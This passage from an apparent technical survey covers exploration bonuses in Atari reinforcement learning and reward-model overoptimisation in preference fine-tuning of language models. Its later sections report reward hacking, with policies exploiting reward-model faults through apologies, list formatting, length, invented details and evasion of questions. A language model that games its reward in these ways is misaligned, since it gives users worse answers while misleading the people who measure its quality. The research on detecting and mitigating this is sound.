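Burda and colleagues went further and removed the next state from the prediction problem. Their method, random network distillation or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights and never changes. The predictor f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the images that the agent sees. The bonus for an image s is

‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

Although the target's output is meaningless, the predictor's error indicates how unfamiliar an input is, because networks are usually more accurate on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the lower the predictor's error was on new examples of it.

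In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible image, which would eliminate the bonus even in places the agent has never visited. The digit experiment suggests that this does not happen in ordinary training. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the loss of the bonus through generalisation as one of two serious drawbacks of RND, along with the need to initialise the random network properly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent and to analyse how it shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which is doubtful when one network produces them all.

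The RND agent estimates future game score and future exploration bonuses separately. The score estimate counts only rewards before "game over", while the bonus estimate also includes bonuses from later games. If the bonus estimate stopped at "game over" too, the agent would avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room, since dying would forfeit all future bonuses. If the score estimate included later games, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat.

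Burda and colleagues combined RND with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained agents for 1.97 billion frames on most games. They compared it with PPO alone and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state, keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Game | PPO, no bonus | RND | Next-state error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
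| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND clearly outperformed PPO on three of the six games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. In one run, an agent with no access to the score found 21 rooms.

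The RND agent rarely solved the puzzle at the end of the level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key can open only one door, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The agent therefore has to save two keys by passing up two easier doors and the immediate points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to make up for those points. They conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not deep exploration, which requires coordinated decisions over a long time and is what the tabular bonuses were designed for.

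Both bonuses later reappeared in language-model training, the curiosity module with preference data and RND with answers that a program can check.

### Novelty within an episode, and returning before exploring

RND's bonus for a room fades permanently once the predictor has learned it, so the agent has little reason to cross familiar rooms again on the way to unfamiliar ones. Never Give Up, an agent DeepMind researchers introduced in 2020, adds a bonus that resets at the start of every episode. It learns image features with an inverse model, as the curiosity module does, and stores the features of images from the current episode. An image gets a larger bonus if its features are far from their nearest stored neighbours. The agent multiplies this bonus by an RND factor that fades across episodes. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where RND had found no positive reward.

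Its successor, Agent57, trains a family of policies that range from strongly exploratory to purely reward-seeking, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose which one to run. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It also used far more data than the earlier agents and changed several other parts of the learning algorithm, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

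Go-Explore (2019) explores without adding a novelty bonus to the reward. It keeps an archive of distinct situations it has reached, picks a promising one, returns to it, and then explores from there with random actions. The first version returned by restoring a saved state of the game, which required no skill and carried no risk of dying on the way. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) cites a Go-Explore score of 400,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, about fifty times RND's average. This suggests that much of the game's difficulty lies in getting back to the edge of the explored area. However, restoring states only works in a simulator that allows it.

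### The noisy TV

An agent with a bonus for surprise may stay at a source of randomness indefinitely, because it mistakes irreducible randomness for epistemic uncertainty. The usual thought experiment uses a television showing static, but a coin would also work. The best prediction for a fair coin that shows 0 or 1 is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so the bonus is as large after a million tosses as it was at the start.

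This happened in Montezuma's Revenge without a television. Burda and colleagues made the game less predictable by having it sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent with the next-state bonus learned to move back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO with no bonus. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment directly by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually found the reward consistently.

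The curiosity module resists noise that the agent can't affect. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the image with static in the 270-step version of the maze, its score remained perfect, while the pixel-predicting version's score fell sharply. But the module fails when the agent can change the picture on a TV with a remote control, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes. The picture then helps the inverse model guess the action, so the encoder keeps information about it. The forward model still can't predict which picture comes next, so the bonus never fades.

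RND instead avoids the problem by using a target that always gives the same output for the same image. There is nothing random to predict, so an agent that steps back and forth across a boundary soon uses up the bonus for both sides. An endless supply of new images could still attract the agent if the predictor failed to generalise across them. Burda and colleagues also noticed a milder attraction to danger. Once their agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates, perhaps because such moments were rare in its experience.

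*How to Stay Curious* reports that counts reliably avoid noisy TVs in small grid worlds, whereas Pathak and colleagues argue that counts fall into the same trap. Both can be true, because the result depends on how many different pictures the TV can show. If it has 20, each count soon rises and the bonus disappears. A screen of static at the resolution CTS uses has about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible pictures, so almost every picture would have an exact count of zero and the bonus would not shrink.

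The oldest remedy is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. A coin flip then gives no reward, because its error stays at 0.25. Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to compute this fall for images, and Burda and colleagues thought the existing methods needed too much computation to scale. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead trains features to be similar for consecutive images. The features of random images should then move towards a common average that is easy to predict, though the paper offers this as an intuition.

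### The rest of the Atari games

Most of the progress described so far came from a handful of games, and each group used its own learning algorithm and amount of data. Ali Taïga and colleagues compared the bonuses by adding each one to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames per game. Rainbow combines several improvements on DQN. The bonuses were pseudo-counts from CTS, pseudo-counts from the neural density model PixelCNN, the curiosity module and RND. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally picks a random action. They also tested NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of giving a bonus.

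Each bonus was first tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary, and scores were averaged over five runs. CTS, PixelCNN and RND all reached about 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy, while the curiosity module was only slightly better than the baselines. The newer RND was thus no better than pseudo-counts from 2016, and replacing CTS with PixelCNN, a stronger density model, did not improve the score.

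The advantage disappeared on the other six sparse-reward games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. The bonuses showed no visible difference from ε-greedy on these games, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was significantly better than all of them. Researchers had called the games hard because a DQN with random exploration did badly on them, but Rainbow no longer did. Over all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few, which were not mainly the hard ones, and hurt by about as much on others. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse elsewhere. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy across the suite, despite a poor result on Montezuma's Revenge.

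Tuning on a single game may have explained why the bonuses did poorly on others. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that doesn't explore gets almost nothing, so tuning favours a large bonus. In a game such as Asterix, where points are easy to find, the same bonus draws the agent away from them. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore tuned CTS and RND again on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. Scores rose on those five, and the advantage of CTS over ε-greedy on Seaquest grew from 120% to 140%, but easy games outside the set did not improve. Longer training, even for a billion frames, did not help on the hard games. Better tuning alone would not have made these bonuses work well across games, and a good score on one game was poor evidence that a method explores well in general.

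The comparison puts RND at a disadvantage in one respect. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), reports using only the bonus formula and leaving out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical to the final score. This is the right design for isolating the bonus, but we can learn less from it about complete systems such as Agent57.

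### What a perfect maximiser would do

An agent may score poorly in these experiments because the learning algorithm failed to maximise the bonus or because the bonus rewarded the wrong behaviour. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, isolate the second cause by working out what an agent would do if it maximised its intrinsic reward exactly.

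In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action is a permanent choice between inspection mode and play mode. In inspection mode, the agent is told whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, it isn't told, but the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent controls with its buttons and a colour that changes at random. The agent knows the rule behind the display from the start, so it learns nothing about the machine by watching. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

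Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if its record of actions and observations can be used to simulate the other's record to any accuracy, whatever the truth about the alarm. An agent that inspected can simulate the display by tossing coins, but an agent that played can't simulate the inspection, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. If an agent inspects with probability s, its worst-case error in reproducing the answer is (1 − s)/2, which falls from 1/2 if it never inspects to 0 if it always does.

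Three kinds of intrinsic reward nevertheless make the agent skip the inspection.

- **Counts.** With the pseudo-count bonus of Bellemare and colleagues and a simple frequency model, the bonus for seeing a symbol is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has appeared. After inspection, almost every observation is 0. Over 100 observations this gives a total bonus of at most about 20, while an agent that plays and sees fifty 0s and 25 each of two other symbols collects 30. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, all optimal policies skip the inspection.
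- **Surprise.** The reward is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then saw. The random colour is worth one bit at every reading of the display, however often the agent has seen it. All optimal policies play, for any discount below 1.
- **Empowerment.** This reward measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. Choosing the digit is worth one bit while the display is on and nothing when it is off, so the agent keeps it on.

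The first result complicates a theoretical argument for pseudo-counts. Bellemare and colleagues had shown, for a broad class of density models, that the pseudo-count bonus is at least as large as the information the model gains from an image, so it should lead to at least as much exploration as a bonus based on that information gain. In the alarm example, however, the bonus is also large where the agent has nothing to learn about the machine, which is enough to change the agent's choice.

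Rewards for information do better because they depend on how much the agent's beliefs about the machine change. One such reward is the KL divergence between its beliefs after and before an observation. The display doesn't change these beliefs, so it produces no reward. With the KL reward, or a similar one based on squared changes in probability (the Brier reward), the agent inspects for every finite horizon and every discount below 1.

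Viteri and colleagues prove that, under both rewards, any policy that explores strictly better earns strictly more. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, that the agent initially gives every world a positive probability, and that it maximises the undiscounted total reward. The alarm example doesn't meet these conditions because the alarm's delay can be any whole number, which makes the number of possible worlds infinite. Without a discount, every policy in that example eventually collects the same two bits of information in expectation, so the agent is indifferent between inspecting and playing. For infinitely many worlds, the proof needs further restrictions on the set of worlds and on the initial probabilities.

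The agent's choices also depend on how the reward measures a change in belief. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Measured by information gained, the first is worth 4 bits and the second 3. But if the reward is the sum of absolute changes in probability, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 1 for each of its three steps, so the agent prefers the second even though it learns less.

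All these results concern optimal policies under known rules. Viteri and colleagues trained no agents, and they point out that an agent may gather more evidence during training, before it settles on the optimal policy. An Atari agent starts the game thousands of times and will try most first moves by chance, so a choice that is irreversible within one episode is much less harmful to it than to the agent with the alarm.

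## What changes when the reward is learned from human comparisons

When a language model writes a new kind of answer during preference training, the score comes from a reward model, which may be wrong about answers of that kind. An Atari agent that enters a new room, by contrast, sees its real score there. The classic proofs for exploration bonuses assume that trying an option reveals something true about its value, that the agent can recover from a bad try, and that the bonus shrinks as experience accumulates. Recovery is easier in text than in a video game, but the other two conditions hold only if people keep labelling new responses.

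### The next state is known and the reward is not

Once a language model chooses a token, the next state is certain because it is the existing text plus that token. A curiosity module that rewards errors in predicting the next state therefore gives the model no useful signal. Any errors the forward model still made would reflect the limits of that network, not ignorance about the world.

For the same reason, mistakes are easy to undo. Any prompt can come up again, and a program can restart the response from any earlier token, much as Go-Explore restores a saved game. The agent on the chain had to spend episodes learning what each button did. A language model never has to learn what its actions do, but it doesn't know which complete response people will prefer. Each label requires a person's attention, while generating a response takes only a little computing time, so researchers mostly judge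 exploration methods for preference training by how many labels they need.

### Novelty among responses that never recur

Counting exact responses is useless for an exploration bonus because almost every response is new. A useful bonus needs a similarity measure under which two paraphrases of one proof are nearly the same and a different proof is new.

Most novel strings are also worthless. A hundred random tokens differ more from anything the model has written than a new proof does. In Super Mario Bros., seeking novelty also led to progress for a while, because an agent that died early saw only familiar scenes. Writing nonsense doesn't cut a language model off in the same way, so the model can keep producing novel text without writing anything useful. The KL penalty discourages nonsense, but it equally discourages a correct proof that the reference model would rarely write.

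The choice of similarity measure makes a large difference. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted random network distillation to text, but used the prediction error to penalise unfamiliar responses rather than reward them. Their predictor learned to copy the hidden state of a reward model on ordinary responses to school mathematics problems. They then picked the answer with the highest reward score minus prediction error from 512 candidates. At the best setting, 81.0% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 71.2% without the penalty. When the predictor had to copy a random network instead, which had worked well enough for game screens, the best figure was only 74.9%.

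Yu and colleagues also found that larger predictors, which copied the reward model's features more accurately, gave slightly worse results. They suggest that such a predictor also reproduces unfamiliar features too well. Critics of RND had warned of this loss of signal through generalisation.

### What a comparison can teach

Pulling a slot machine's arm returns a reward, but a rater only reports which of two responses is better. This label is less informative when the gap in reward between the responses is larger. If the rater prefers the better response with probability p, the label has variance p(1 − p), which under the Bradley–Terry model is also the statistical information that one label carries about the gap. This information is 0.25 for two equally good responses and about 0.007 for a gap of 5, where the rater prefers the better one 99.3% of the time. Estimating the gap with a standard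 error of 0.5 therefore takes 16 labels in the first case and about 600 in the second.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the error in the estimated reward gap between two responses is roughly the error in the win rate p divided by p(1 − p). Mistaking a win rate of 50% for 51% changes the estimated gap by 0.04, while mistaking 99.3% for 98.3% changes it by 0.9. If every new response is compared with one from a weak reference model, it nearly always wins, so the labels do little to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the reward gap.

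Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, which can distort a measure of uncertainty. If one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10, the models predict exactly the same preference but differ by 10 points on each response. No comparison could resolve that disagreement, so a bonus based on it would never shrink. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Another solution is to measure uncertainty about the difference between the two scores instead of about each score separately.

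### When raters disagree

Human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Labels for two equally good responses would therefore stay unpredictable, and a bonus for surprising labels would never fade, just as a bonus for surprising observations never fades for an agent watching television static.

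Choosing pairs whose predicted win rate is near 50% can lead to the same problem. Labels on these pairs are the most informative while the true gap is unknown. But once 400 labels have shown that two responses are about equal, the prediction is still 50% even though there is little left to learn. More labels also won't resolve the disagreement if half the raters like short answers and half like long ones.

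The remedy is to model randomness in the labels separately from uncertainty about the reward. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated rater that draws each label at random according to a preference probability. A set of small networks on top of the reward model represents uncertainty about the reward. As labels accumulate, these networks can come to agree even though individual labels remain unpredictable.

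### The same bonus with and without new labels

A reward model may score two responses to the same prompt after training on many responses like the first and few like the second. Its error estimates for the two scores will then differ. Optimistic methods add the estimated error to the score, while pessimistic methods subtract it.

| Response | Estimated reward | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score | True reward |
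|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Odd | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Optimism chooses the odd response and pessimism the familiar one. Since the odd response is actually bad, pessimism is right this time.

Human comparisons of the two responses soon correct the optimistic choice. The true gap in reward is 2, so a rater prefers the familiar response 88% of the time, and two raters in a row do so 78% of the time. If the reward model's error is treated as the standard deviation of a bell curve and the familiar response is held at 1.0, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate for the odd response to about 0.2 ± 0.7 after two labels favoring the familiar one. The odd response's optimistic score is then 0.9, below the familiar response's 1.1, so the optimistic rule switches to the familiar response. As in the bandit proofs, the two bad tries have led to a better reward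 model.

If nobody labels the odd response, its estimated reward stays at 0.6 ± 0.8. The policy keeps producing it, and the optimistic score that training maximises has risen from 1.1 to 1.4 while the true reward has fallen from 1 to −1. Without labels to reduce it, the uncertainty acts like a permanent bonus for a bad response. A novelty bonus in the style of RND would eventually fade as its prediction error on odd responses shrank, but nobody would have found out that those responses were bad.

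A frozen reward model can mislead training even without a bonus. Suppose there are 1,000 odd responses, each truly worth −1, and the reward model's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of 0.8. The highest-scored of these would get about 1.6 on average, so a policy that maximises the score would choose it over the familiar response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. Two are common, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third makes up 2% of the model's output and is the worst, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Strong optimisation then moves probability to the third answer, just as a small β favoured the rare response C in the earlier example. An optimistic bonus favours overrated responses even more, because the largest errors tend to occur where the reward model had little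 training data.

### How far a frozen reward model can be trusted

Tracing this effect with human raters would take many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scored response as the winner. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

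They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

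reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

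The two constants reflect different kinds of error. If the proxy were the true reward plus random noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

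Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of preference data. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their other settings.

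Later work found similar curves with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Another curve with a single peak fits about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the pattern is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and that it can appear before the first pass through the training data ends.

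Training can exploit quite simple faults in a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. If the reward model were frozen, each apology would earn the same high score no matter how often the policy repeated it.

The gold model shows how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. For example, Gao and colleagues mention raters who choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. More labels would not correct a consistent mistake of this kind, as with the slot machine whose display overstated its payouts.

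### Labels on the current policy's responses

Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model was not trained on. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error decision-dependent because it depends on the policy that training produces. The obvious remedy is to collect labels on that policy's responses and refit the reward model.

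Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If k rounds of labels divide the distance d into equal parts, and a and b stay the same across rounds, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with one round. The second round adds 0.69·b·d, but the fourth adds only 0.29·b·d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, using responses from the previous round's policy. With the first round's reward model, the gold score collapsed to negative values once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The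 gains were roughly logarithmic, flattening after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

Keeping the labels from every round worked best. But training only on the newest labels also prevented the collapse, even though the reward model then had no more data than in the first round. So the improvement came at least partly from which responses the raters judged. This is good evidence for refreshing the reward model, but it doesn't show that an exploration bonus helps, because the new responses came from ordinary sampling.

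New labels did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the last trained policy, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the reference model each round was safer. The trained policy had lost much of its randomness, so it probably also produced fewer responses that the reward model could learn something new from.

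Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. They report that earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a time and then deteriorated sharply, and that adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter model and a simulated rater, their full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Updating the reward model does not account for the whole gain, because the method also used uncertainty to pick the comparisons.

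When accurate labels are scarce, their timing matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares training runs in which random audits fine the policy. A fine of 1 on half the responses, for example, averages the same as a fine of 10 on one response in twenty. At the same expected fine, frequent mild audits raised the quality of the responses, as rated by a judge, while rare severe ones hardly changed it. Frequent checks give the policy a more regular signal, which is a reason to spread a small number of trusted labels over training.

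### Subtracting the uncertainty

If new labels are unavailable, the error estimate can serve as a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes the case for pessimism, which means that training should use a lower reward when the reward model is less certain about a response.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same labels, each with a different random start and order of data. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. If the five scores for an odd response are 1.7, 1.2, 0.6, 0.0 and −0.5, the mean is 0.6, the minimum is −0.5 and the variance-penalised score at λ = 0.5 is 0.29. A familiar response that all five models score close to 1.0 would score higher than the odd one under each rule, by the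 largest margin under the minimum.

In best-of-n experiments by Coste and colleagues, taking the minimum of several reward models' scores, or penalising the variance between them, prevented overoptimisation for n up to 12,500. Taking the mean did so only when the labels were free of noise. With a quarter of the labels flipped, combining the models improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

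Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single reward model with three output layers achieves gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models.

A second method needs only one reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers how wrong the weights of a linear reward model might be, given its features on responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. Let Δ be the error in the weights and Σ the covariance of those features, and suppose that ΔᵀΣΔ is at most B. The score of a response with features h can then be too high by at most

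√B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

This is the elliptical bonus from linear bandits, and the pessimistic method subtracts it. The classic learner adds the same quantity because it will observe the reward of whatever it tries.

Yu and colleagues make the same sign change with curiosity. They had Llama-3.2-3B generate up to 512 candidate answers to each question from three benchmarks, then chose among them. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

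| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward minus prediction error | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training problems had supplied the predictor's data. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was evidently so unreliable there that using it made the results worse. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer higher even though it lacked the required final line, while the penalty favoured a short, correct answer that had it.

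### Errors that all the reward models share

Disagreement among reward models reveals an error only if some of the models avoid it. Coste and colleagues used simulated labels, and their five models started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and pretrained five networks from scratch, then fine-tuned each five times. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet two models with different pretraining chose different responses more than half the time when each picked the best of 16.

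Combining reward models with different pretraining helped most. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, responses chosen by the mean score of five such models beat the unoptimised model's responses in 90% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single one. Under reinforcement learning, however, response quality still sometimes fell while the combined score rose.

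The policy had found faults that all five reward models shared. In the preference data for a dialogue assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. After training against the five models together, about 50% of the assistant's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was overall quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy.

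Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by how such ensembles extrapolate. Models trained on the same preferences tend to disagree about close comparisons near their training data, but far from it they may all make the same mistake. If the ensemble scores a list-formatted response at 1.5 ± 0.1 when it is really worth 0.5, a pessimistic penalty will subtract almost nothing, and an optimistic bonus will add too little to prioritize the response for labeling. The policy will still produce lists because they score highly, so raters may see them through ordinary online sampling. A bonus based on disagreement therefore helps find only the errors that the reward models disagree about.

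Using reward models from different families does not always solve the problem. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an ensemble of reward models from several families lowered the judged quality of responses below what the policy achieved with no audit. The policies learned to exploit whatever each reward model failed to check, inventing specific details under one and avoiding the question under another. The paper concludes that improving what a reward model can verify matters more than choosing one from an unrelated family.

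### What pessimism gives up

The case for pessimism is strongest when training has to rely on labels already collected. If the odd response is bad, choosing it loses 2 points every time, and no later information will correct the mistake. But if we take the estimate of 0.6 ± 0.8 at face value, there is a 31% chance that the odd response is better than the familiar one. Finding out for certain would raise the score of every later answer by 0.16 points on average. A pessimistic policy never gathers the labels needed to find out, because it avoids the response.

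Xie and colleagues make this objection to offline preference training in general, which they consider limited to behaviour that the reference model and existing data already support. In practice, a penalty can also rule out responses only slightly out of the ordinary. Coste and colleagues note that using the minimum of several scores sometimes lowers performance, and Yu and colleagues say the same of a penalty that keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original model's.

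Pessimism can even fail to distinguish between responses. Suppose three reward functions all fit the existing labels. The first rates responses A and B as good, the second B and C, and the third A and C. Each response is bad under one of the functions, so scoring responses by their lowest reward makes all three look equally bad. Yet a random choice would be good two times in three, whichever function is true. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that pessimism succeeds for one class of reward functions but constructs another in which there may be no response that is acceptable under every function that fits the data.

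Raters and users don't have to see the same responses. The training system could send raters an unusual response because it might be excellent, while the released model kept giving users the familiar one until the labels came back. A bonus for uncertainty therefore belongs in collecting comparisons, and a penalty for uncertainty belongs in choosing the model to release. How much the bonus would add depends on how often ordinary sampling already produces responses whose predicted reward is uncertain.

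## How much language models explore during fine-tuning

A language model trained without an exploration bonus finds new responses only by sampling, and its samples usually become more alike as training goes on. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that, compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at handling inputs unlike their training data but reduced the diversity of their outputs.

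*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* starts from the complaint that ChatGPT could tell only a handful of jokes. It separates variety in the next token from variety in complete outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. Suppose a model picks one of ten jokes with its first word and then recites it word for word. Over 50 tokens, its entropy averages only 0.05 per token, even though it can tell ten jokes. A model that always tells the same joke but swaps synonyms can have much higher entropy per token.

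Fine-tuning is meant to reduce diversity somewhat, because the model should stop giving bad answers. Exploration suffers when good answers disappear too. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, two responses with equal reward have the same relative probability as in the reference model. If one of them disappears, either the reward model scored them differently or training did not reach the optimum.

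### The early fall in entropy

In fine-tuning with verifiable rewards, most of the policy's randomness disappears early. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with no entropy term and no KL penalty. They measured entropy as an average over generated tokens. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain had occurred.

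They found that one curve fits the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.8, 38% at 0.4 and 45% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the ceiling, because the policy then has no randomness left to give up. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms also produced the same curve.

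The fit is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't prove that preserving entropy would raise accuracy. Cui and colleagues held entropy steady with an entropy term and saw no improvement over other methods. They also note that experiments with other starting models, or with data not generated by the current policy, have shown different patterns.

Their explanation for the fall is that training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do. For a simplified policy with a separate score for every action, and an update called the natural policy gradient,

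change in entropy ≈ −(step size) · Cov(log π(a), A(a)),

where A(a) is the advantage of action a and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely actions tend to have high advantages. Take a policy that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, with an entropy of 0.50. If the common answer is correct and training raises it to 90%, entropy falls to 0.33. If the rare answer is correct and rises to 30%, entropy increases to 0.61. A pretrained model's likely answers are more often right than its unlikely ones, so the first case dominates. Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance throughout training, and a larger one on easy problems.

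A small number of tokens account for much of this effect. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

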